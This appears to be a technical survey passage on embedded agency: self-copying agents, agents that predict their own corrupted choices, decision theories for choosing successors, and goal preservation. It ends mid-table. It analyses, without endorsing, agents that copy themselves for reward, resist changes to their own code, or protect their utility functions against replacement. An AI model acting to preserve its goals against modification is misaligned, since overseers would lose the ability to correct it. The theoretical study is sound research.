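The one-step equation has a single successor, which either acts or doesn't. An agent that puts the new lever program on two machines also has to consider the case in which only one fails. Suppose one working machine is enough, and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time. Both then fail 1 per cent of the time, so the pair is worth 0.99 × 0.767 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.761, compared with 0.710 for a single machine. The spare is worth building if building it lowers expected utility by less than 0.051. The spare adds nothing if the same bug or power cut would stop both machines.

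This is easy to work out because the utility depends on the lever. If the utility depends instead on what the agent itself will observe, as AIXI's rewards do, the agent first needs a rule for which copies' observations count. Orseau (2014) studies several such rules in two companion papers, *The Multi-slot Framework* and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*. Each agent occupies a slot, such as a computer or a robot body, and at every step the environment can copy it to other slots or delete it. To keep the analysis manageable, Orseau assumes the copies do not affect one another.

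A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies, while a slot-centred agent counts only those received in one slot. The copy-centred agent can't give every copy full weight, because the weighted sum of rewards could then be infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubled at each step and the discount factor were 0.9, each step would have 1.8 times the weight of the one before. Orseau therefore divides the weight equally among the copies made at each step.

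In one experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of *R*′ or move to a new slot for a reward of *R*. If it moves, the environment erases it from the old slot. The copy-centred agent moves if *R* is greater than *R*′. The slot-centred agent stays as long as *R*′ is above zero, because it doesn't count anything that happens after it leaves.

The other experiment delays the deletion. The new copy receives *R*, while the original receives 0, stays for one more step and then disappears. With discount factor γ, never copying is worth *R*′/(1 − γ) to the copy-centred agent. If it copies at every opportunity, half of the weight goes to an original that earns nothing more. The value *V* therefore satisfies *V* = *R*/2 + γ*V*/2, which gives *R*/(2 − γ). The agent copies itself only if

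$$R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

When γ is 0.9, *R* has to be more than 11 times *R*′, and when γ is 0.99, more than 101 times. The agent treats the doomed original like a 50 per cent chance of a failure worth zero, even though nothing in this experiment is random and one copy always survives to collect *R*. An agent that valued the total reward produced in all slots would copy itself whenever *R* was greater than *R*′.

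With enough experience, ordinary AIXI also copies itself if *R* is greater than *R*′ by any margin, but for a worse reason. Only the copies that received *R* are left to make later choices, so AIXI never expects to be the copy that disappears. In a talk on the two papers, Orseau described a person who is duplicated while asleep. One copy wakes in a blue room and receives $100,000, and the other wakes in a red room and is painlessly killed. If this is repeated for 1,000 nights without the money, anyone still alive remembers waking only in blue rooms.

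Orseau also considers a slot-centred version of AIXI that knows its environment allows copying and delayed deletion, but not which slot it occupies. It ignores any hypothesis on which it has left its slot, so it assumes it has always been there. If copying and staying earn the same reward, and something forces the agent to follow a fixed policy for long enough, it will keep to that policy afterwards, since any change might move it out of the slot it cares about. Whether it agrees to a transfer to new hardware therefore depends on whether it has made such transfers before.

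## Agents that are part of their environment

When an environment can copy or delete an agent, the agent is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and the line between the two in the standard loop is only a modelling assumption. Researchers call this line the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Drawing it involves three assumptions. First, the agent learns about the world only through a fixed set of observations and affects it only through a fixed set of actions. Second, nothing outside the agent can read or alter the process that picks its actions. Third, the environment depends on the agent only through its actions, so the same actions lead to the same observations (or the same probabilities for them) however the actions were chosen. The video-game player whom Demski and Garrabrant compare to AIXI satisfies all three, since the game only turns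 button presses into pixels.

Suppose the agent in the lever example installs its successor on a hundred machines that communicate over a public network. A message between two machines could count as an action, which would make each machine a separate agent. Or it could count as part of the successor's thinking, in which case anyone who delays the message interferes with a decision. If the successor later rents another machine with a camera, it gains observations that were not in the original set.

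A technician who edits the program on ten of the machines alters the decision process from outside. Something outside can also affect an agent's results just by reading its decision process. In a game devised by Soares, a box of ten prizes gives each agent one. An agent could crack the box with a very long computation and take all ten, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. Two agents that take the same action can get different results because one did more computation. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a weak objection to AIXI, since an agent that controls its own computations could learn from experience which ones produce heat.

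Copies make actions harder to evaluate even if nobody interferes. When a hundred machines run the same program on the same inputs, they all press or all wait, so the agent can't work out the effect of one machine's action by varying it and holding the other ninety-nine fixed.

### The anvil

A standard illustration of the problem is an agent that drops an anvil on its own hardware. Suppose dropping an anvil on the lever guarantees a press, which is worth 1 instead of the 0.5 from pressing by hand, but the anvil then rolls onto the agent's computer and crushes it. Pressing by hand forever is worth 5. An agent that believes nothing in the environment can affect its decision process expects to continue pressing by hand after the anvil falls, so it values dropping the anvil at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. It therefore drops the anvil and gets only 1, because it can't press the lever again once its computer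 is crushed.

A failure branch could prevent this. If *p* is the chance that the anvil destroys the computer, and destruction is worth nothing, dropping the anvil is worth 5.5 − 4.5*p*. The agent should refuse if *p* is above about 11 per cent. But it can't learn *p* from its own history, which contains no case of its destruction.

An agent may have seen anvils flatten other boxes. To use this evidence to predict what an anvil would do to the agent itself, it has to work out that one of the boxes it sees is the one choosing its actions. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, AIXI treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent to fit into. An agent could instead represent what it knows by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. MIRI leaves open whether this is the right structure.

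The agent would need more than a correct *p* to calculate EU′∗, because the failure branch doesn't specify what happens next. If the anvil only dents the computer, the damaged program might press at random, jam the lever or install its own successor. The agent would have to predict that program's actions at every later step, as it does for the intended successor. The branch is also unclear for the hundred machines with ten edited copies, because it assumes the planned successor either acted or didn't.

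Orseau and Ring's space-time model avoids a boundary between agent and environment by having the environment compute everything, including the agent. But Demski and Garrabrant object that the model evaluates agents from the viewpoint of a designer outside the universe, which an embedded agent can't occupy. More recent proposals keep actions and observations, but the agent's hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its observations.

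### Predicting actions and observations together

AIXI predicts its observations but takes its actions as given. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate the whole sequence of actions and observations. Joint AIXI can therefore learn from its own behavior. Suppose it thinks its memory is equally likely to be intact or damaged, and that it presses a button 90% of the time if its memory is intact and 50% of the time if it is damaged. If it then finds that it has waited instead, the odds are 5 to 1 that its memory is damaged.

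However, Joint AIXI doesn't use these self-predictions when it plans. Its past actions affect its beliefs about the world, but it maximizes over later actions in the same way as AIXI.

Joint AIXI's predictions can also go wrong. Like AIXI, it is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so they don't necessarily include one that describes how it acts. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their example, each action is 0 or 1 and the observation repeats it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to all the correct observations so far shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary model, this probability stays above a fixed positive number.

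Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 at every step fixes this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled model learns any deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, for any sequence of actions. It follows that the original model's lost probability keeps going to the sequence ending rather than to a wrong observation. An agent that treats missing probability as a chance of death would therefore keep expecting that it might die, even in a harmless world.

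These results don't show that joint AIXI would behave badly, because it might never choose the troublesome actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would. They also leave open whether rescaling works in random environments, though they think it's unlikely.

### Reflective oracles

Adding more powerful hypotheses does not solve this problem, because an agent that plans with them is harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano ended this regress with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Given a program, an input and a number *p*, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*.

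This can lead to paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that queries an oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so either definite answer is wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, here one half. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time and there is no contradiction.

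In reflective AIXI, both the hypotheses and the agent are programs with access to such an oracle, so the hypotheses can include worlds with other agents just as powerful. If the true world is among them, it has positive prior weight (a "grain of truth"), and the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history it actually experiences. The agent can therefore learn to predict a successor on a separate machine, even one as powerful as itself. This doesn't help it evaluate a change to its own code, because reflective AIXI still plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

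No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate at least one by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strength of reflective AIXI because it yields an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for an approximate answer.

The oracle hides a program's failure to produce an output, because it can divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any way. This removes the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the agent needs another way to represent its own end, such as an endless run of blank observations.

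### An agent that predicts its own later choices

To account for damage to its later self, an agent has to use its predictions of what that self will do. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, which learns separate models of its environment and its own policy. It picks the best action for the present step, assuming that all its later actions will follow the policy model.

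Wyeth's agent works in a similar way but uses a single model ξ of actions and observations, built with a reflective oracle. After history *h*, it chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Bigr],$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i* and γᵢ its discount factor. The maximum covers only the present action, and the expectation covers the later ones, good or bad. (Because the agent conditions on its action, it treats the action as evidence as well as a cause.)

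Wyeth illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose a visit to such a room is worth 10 if the robot behaves and −20 if it doesn't, and it has misbehaved on six visits out of ten. AIXI keeps going back, because each time it plans to behave and so values the visit at 10. Wyeth's agent calculates 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 and stays out.

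The guarantee for this agent requires that the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption all be computable with the oracle's help, and that the corruption leave every action at least a fixed minimum chance of occurring. The agent's estimates of each action's value then converge to the true values, including the effects of later corruption, and its choices become arbitrarily close to optimal. The second requirement is very important because it makes the agent try every action from time to time.

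Without forced exploration, an agent that distrusts itself may never find out that it was wrong. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which an agent wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will choose to swim, it stays on the shore and never gets evidence to the contrary. AIXI would jump in because it assumes it will make the best choice once it is in the water, which is the same assumption that sends the robot back into the radiation.

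Wyeth tried to solve this by proving that an agent behaves close to optimally in a deterministic environment if it has enough self-trust, meaning it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own decision rule. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Catt and colleagues had proved that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, but only under a condition that rules out cases like the swimmer. The condition is roughly that an unusual action must not leave the agent much further from optimal behavior than its usual actions do. They conjectured that it holds except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a counterexample that uses the standard simplicity-weighted hypotheses.

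### The embedded Bayes-optimal agent

Meulemans and colleagues start from "universes", hypotheses that each generate the agent's actions and observations together. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in after every action and every observation. The resulting mixture, ρ, splits into a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next observation given that action.

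The embedded Bayes-optimal agent then ignores its self-model when it plans. It searches all policies for the one that does best according to its environment model. If radiation scrambles the cleaning robot's actions, this agent may learn to predict the scrambled actions accurately and still plan as though it will follow the policy it chooses. The agent's total destruction can affect the plan, because the environment model can predict that rewards will stop whatever the agent does. But a change to how the agent chooses actions affects the plan only through what its past actions reveal about its universe.

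Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with a reflective oracle, this agent's hypotheses include universes that contain the agent itself, provided the rest of the universe is also computable with the oracle. Its predictions, including those about its own actions, therefore converge to the truth, but only for the history it actually experiences. They also prove that any deterministic policy is optimal for some set of beliefs that experience will never contradict. For example, an agent convinced that any change to its code would be disastrous would never make one, and so would never learn otherwise.

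They also define agents that plan *k* steps ahead and rely on the self-model after that. Apart from a scaling factor, the value of an action is

$$Q^{k}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}(hao,a')\,\bigr],\qquad Q^{1}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\bigl[\,r+\gamma V_{\rho}(hao)\,\bigr].$$

Here *V*ρ is the value of continuing as the self-model predicts. With *k* = 1, the agent accounts for anything that will alter its next choice. With *k* = 10, it assumes it will choose its next nine actions well, so it would overlook corruption that lasts only nine steps.

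For every fixed *k*, Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks *k* steps ahead never converges to the best plan, even though its hypotheses include the truth. They prove convergence if *k* grows without limit and the agent's calculation errors shrink to zero. But as *k* grows, the agent ignores its self-model for more steps, including any evidence that its later self will act differently.

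Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative to the reflective oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own mixture ρ. It doesn't reassign missing probability, so the agent can treat that probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. But it supports only approximate planning over a finite number of steps. They list as an open problem how an embedded agent can safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals.

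### A model that has to fit inside the agent

All the agents built on oracles have unlimited computing power. A physical agent has to fit its model of the world into its own memory, and the world contains the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model would need a self-model as big as the agent. If the agent has *N* bits of memory, recording their exact state generally takes all *N*, which leaves none for modeling the rest of the world, including the lever.

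A short description of the environment may still fit inside an agent. A program can contain its own source code, and an agent could in principle know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. But it can't work out all the consequences. If it tries to predict its next decision by running a complete simulation of itself, that simulation has to run another simulation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle avoids this by supplying the answer directly.

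Without an oracle, the agent has to use hypotheses that are all somewhat wrong. Bayesian learning still limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of any one hypothesis. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent can fall behind it by at most about 10 bits in total, on a logarithmic score. But the agent's beliefs may swing between hypotheses forever, and it may be badly wrong about hidden causes, such as whether a particular circuit board is making its decisions.

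Unlimited computing power also removes one of the main reasons to build a successor. Wyeth notes that AIXI would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. For the same reason, it would gain nothing from a successor that only thinks faster. Oracle-based models can represent the possible harm from a change to the agent and the benefit of a better motor or sensor, but they give no value to better reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter call unbounded computation a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and the main one, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

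## Judging actions the successor might not take

An agent can't work out in advance what a better reasoner will do, so Fallenstein and Soares have it first evaluate the successor's fallback policy. Both agents have such a policy, and each follows its own unless it finds a proof that another action is at least as good. The agent doesn't know which proofs the successor will find, but a fallback policy can be as simple as doing nothing, so the agent has a much better chance of predicting its results.

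The agent supposes that the successor takes its fallback action, π′_fb(*o*′), whatever it observes. It then checks that this would be at least as good as taking its own fallback action now:

$$P'(*)\cdot EU'_{*}+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'_{fb}(o'))\;\ge\;EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$

In the lever example, let the agent's present policy be its fallback, worth 0.656. Suppose the new program's fallback response is worth 0.85 if the lever is loose and 0.45 if it is stiff. The left-hand side is then 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.665, so the condition holds. (It would fail if the new fallback were only as good as the present policy, because installing is riskier.) If the successor's real action is also never worse than its fallback action, installing the program is worth at least 0.665. The true figure is 0.710, but the agent never has to find this out. (It does have to prove that the real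 action is never worse, and the Löbian obstacle makes this difficult.)

The condition requires a utility for an action that the successor may never take. Fallenstein and Soares assume that EU′ supplies one for every observation and action. A year later, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), they asked where such utilities could come from and pointed out that a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, an agent has to describe a world in which the program does something it does not do.

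*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three ways to construct the imaginary world in which an agent takes a given action. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, as if the agent had learned that it happened. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, changing it and its effects while holding everything else fixed. Functional decision theory, which the paper proposes, changes the output of the procedure that chose the action, so the outputs of all copies and all accurate predictions of that procedure change too. The three normally agree about an action such as pulling a lever, because the lever's effect doesn't depend on how a program reaches its decisions.

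### Conditioning on the action

The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If an agent has read its successor's code and is certain the successor will press a lever, it assigns zero probability to the successor waiting. Calculating the expected utility of waiting then requires dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The agent can therefore evaluate fewer of its successor's actions as it learns more about the successor.

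A little uncertainty makes the division possible but can give a bad answer. In a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits the agent and makes it take the other option, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. An agent that is almost certain that it will take the $1 concludes that it would take the $100 only if a ray had hit it, and so would lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, as it expected.

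The same mistake can rule out a good successor. Suppose the new lever program would give its fallback response to a stiff lever only if a voltage spike had scrambled its code, and a scrambled program is worth 0.1. An agent that conditions on the fallback response counts the stiff lever as 0.3 × 0.1 instead of 0.3 × 0.45, which lowers the total from 0.665 to 0.56. The agent refuses to install the program, although nothing is wrong with the program or its fallback.

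An agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, because an unpredictable action can have different effects from a habitual one. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish one random theft, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

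Conditioning also favors actions that are evidence of a good outcome but don't cause it. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a demand for $100 million and an explanation of the scheme only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the demand arrives, paying would be proof that there is no scandal, so a program that conditions on its action pays.

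On average, a program that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. If the program could choose its successor before any of this began, conditioning on each choice would give a higher expected utility for a successor that refuses. Evidential decision theory can therefore recommend a successor that does not follow it.

### Intervening on the action

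To intervene on an action, an agent cuts the links between the action and its causes. Soares treated the installing action this way when deriving the one-step equation. With this method, the fallback response to a stiff lever is worth 0.45 again, because the agent imagines the response without the voltage spike. The trading program keeps its $100 million, since paying can't prevent a scandal.

Some of the severed links matter, though. In one version of matching pennies, an agent and a perfect predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if the choices differ. The agent always loses. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post, describes a causal agent that plays this game repeatedly. After every loss it calculates that the other choice would have won, so it starts to randomize. It ends up valuing heads and tails at 0.5 each, because the predictor chooses each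 half the time. Yet it values "I take some action" at 0, because it expects to lose whichever side it picks. An agent that conditions on its action values all three at 0.

This inconsistency matters for choosing a successor because the agent may know only that the successor "will take some action". Suppose a new program can toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee, and that tossing it is worth 0.5. This is much better than "whatever I would do", which is worth 0, but no better than heads, which is also worth 0.5. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which Death predicts where a person will be and waits there. A causal agent that values survival at $1,000,000 won't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it an even chance of escaping.

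A commenter on the forum post noted that an ordinary reinforcement learner would not have this problem. It would learn to treat its choice as the cause of the predictor's response, which is false but gives the right values.

### Supposing that the program gives a different output

Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent and an accurate prediction of it the same way. When a functional agent considers heads in matching pennies, it supposes that both its decision procedure and the predictor's model of that procedure output heads, so heads is worth 0, the same as "some action".

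The agent may be supposing something mathematically impossible. If a program responds to a stiff lever by pressing it, then "the program responds by waiting" is as false as "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,000", and in standard logic anything follows from a false premise.

The five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, shows how this can make an agent choose badly even in a simple case. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own code and the code of its world. It searches for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", and takes the five if it finds one with *x* greater than *y*. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let *S* be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

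If the agent found a proof of *S*, it would take the five and get $5, so the first half of *S* would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and a conditional with a false premise counts as true. So if *S* is provable, then *S* is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication can also prove *S*. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

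The agent gets its $10 here if it looks for short proofs first and acts on any proof that compares the two options. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this won't work in general. Misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while legitimate proofs do.

Soares and Fallenstein found a related fault when one program evaluates another. Their method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a policy that provably leads to each. Suppose it evaluates a program that always returns Low, where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Because the program provably never returns Medium, the method can also prove "if it returned Medium, the payoff would be 3", and may therefore select Medium as the best policy. An agent that can read its successor's code faces the same problem when it estimates the value of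 options the successor doesn't take.

The method is more reliable when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would never choose a certain policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction. A consistent proof system therefore contains no such proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory way to reason from impossible premises. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the same concession and adds that the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why an agent should suppose anything impossible when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action, which might be true. Meulemans and colleagues also avoid impossible premises. Their embedded agent conditions on its action, and if its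 hypotheses include other agents that work like it, the action is evidence about what they will do. This achieves part of what functional decision theory was meant to achieve, but it is still conditioning.

### A causal agent that installs a one-boxer

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. If the predictor is perfect, the causal agent leaves with $1,000.

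Now suppose the causal agent chooses its successor before the prediction, and the predictor studies the successor the agent installs. Installing a program that takes one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and the successor collects $1,000,000. If the agent keeps its own procedure, the successor gets $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends installing a successor that does not follow it.

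The one-boxer is the better choice whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, for example, the one-boxer is worth an expected $990,000 and the two-boxer $11,000.

The recommendation changes if the predictor has already made its prediction from the agent's old code. Installing a one-boxer can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so by causal reasoning it only gives up $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent would install a successor that does well against predictors who examine it after the installation, and badly against anyone who copied the agent's code earlier. The cut-off is the moment of installation because the agent evaluates a successor by the effects of installing it, which can include later predictions but not earlier ones.

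This lets anyone who has a copy of the original code exploit the successor. Suppose a researcher steals the code and can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse to pay.

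A causal agent rejects the patch. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on what a copy started from the stolen code would do, and that its own choice doesn't affect that copy. If the copy would not install the patch, the virus will come anyway, and refusing to pay would cost an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch. A functional agent would install the patch because it supposes that the copy reaches the same decision.

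### Rational acts and profitable dispositions

Many causal decision theorists accept that the agent should install the one-boxer before the prediction, but deny that this counts against their theory. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that people who can bind themselves to one-boxing in advance should do so. On this view, the later self carries out a plan without deciding anything, so one-boxing still isn't a rational decision. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post, argues that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter objected that this wins the argument by definition.

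*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends taking both boxes when the predictor is one that could really exist, which would rely on statistical patterns in people's choices. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that choosers would then not know whether they were the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the same idea. If a causal agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and cares about the real chooser's winnings, its expected gain from taking one box rather than two is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so it would take one box without being modified. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor that uses only statistics.

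Schwarz also questions whether one-boxers do better overall. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but committed two-boxers get $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers get $1,000. The disposition an agent should install in its successor therefore depends on which problem the successor is more likely to face.

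Yudkowsky and Soares would not count such cases against any theory, because in them an agent is penalized for what it would do in a different problem. They assume that problems are fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what an agent does, or what others predict it will do, in the problem at hand and not on how it decides. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's Revenge is no more unfair than the original Newcomb's problem. An agent choosing a successor can't exclude such cases by assumption, because it has to estimate how often its successor will meet each kind of predictor.

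Much of the argument about the word "rational" makes no difference to an agent choosing its successor before the prediction, because both sides would install a one-boxer. Their advice differs when the prediction has already been made. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it tells its followers to abandon it as soon as they can.

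### Evaluating responses from the prior

An agent would not need to bind itself if it always did what it would have wanted to commit to earlier. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, works this way. In the version that Demski and colleagues call UDT 1.0, the agent's response to an observation *o* is

$$\pi^{*}(o)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\,U\mid\pi^{*}(o)=a\,\bigr],$$

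where *p* is the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before observing *o*. The condition π\*(*o*) = *a* means "I respond to *o* with *a*". As long as the agent has not yet worked out its response, this is an ordinary uncertain statement, and conditioning on it does not mean dividing by zero.

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential agents both compare losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuse.

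But if either of them could choose a successor before the toss, it would choose one that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to replace itself here. Demski and colleagues prove more general results of this kind, under assumptions about fairness and coordination.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate an agent's responses because it considers them one at a time. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, though it knows which press it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other press will be green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below 1/3. It may therefore press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once, but the agent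 has to work out every later response in advance.

An updateless agent should sometimes use evidence. Demski and colleagues change the mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible run of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay.

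An agent can have reason to evaluate a policy from the prior even when no predictor is involved. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. An agent that sends a successor to play for it should therefore send one that keeps low cards hidden.

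An agent that pays after seeing heads knows it will get nothing for its $10, whatever the policy is worth in advance. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects to such choices with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action will bring, it should take the action with the highest payoff. Schwarz similarly argues that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

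The objection does not affect a builder choosing before the toss, whose $45 already accounts for the loss on heads. It has more force against an agent that keeps using its prior after the toss, because that agent's calculation includes $100 it knows it can't have. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different difficulty, that an updateless agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation the agent might meet. An embedded agent can't do this, because it will think of possibilities its earlier self never considered.

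Schwarz suggests getting much of the benefit by changing what an agent wants instead of how it decides. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. To do this, a builder that cares only about money would have to give its successor goals that the builder does not share.

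## Which goals the successor should have

An expected-utility maximizer usually has reason not to give its successor pride or any other goal it doesn't have itself. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of times a lever is pressed would assign zero value to installing a program that prefers the lever at rest, even though that program would fully satisfy its own utility function by doing nothing. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, since an agent is more likely to reach a goal if its later versions still pursue it.

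This argument has several premises. The agent must judge the future by its current utility function, even if that function will later be replaced. It must foresee how a new goal would change its successor's behavior. Its later selves must make the same trade-offs between earlier and later utility as it does. It must choose well enough that small mistakes don't build up over many modifications. Other agents must respond only to what the successor does, not to what its goals are.

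### Three ways to value a new goal

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model of goal change, each action sets the next utility function rather than the next policy, and the successor follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can install any utility function at any time, and no utility function can reward or penalize modification itself.

Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and π the policy it is evaluating. Action *a* puts the utility function *u*′ and the policy π′ in place for the next step. The expected utility of the action then has three possible definitions:

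$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[\,u'(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hao)\,\bigr]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[\,u(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hao)\,\bigr]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[\,u(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hao)\,\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, *V* is the value of continuing, calculated with the same formula one step later. A hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents use the present function *u* throughout, but only the realistic agent accounts for the fact that π′ will choose the actions.

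Suppose the lever agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and presses by hand, which is worth 0.5 per step. It can press and keep its goal, or press and replace its goal with a function that gives every history a utility of 1. A successor with the new function is indifferent among all actions. Suppose it stands idle.

| Value function | Press and keep the goal | Press and replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
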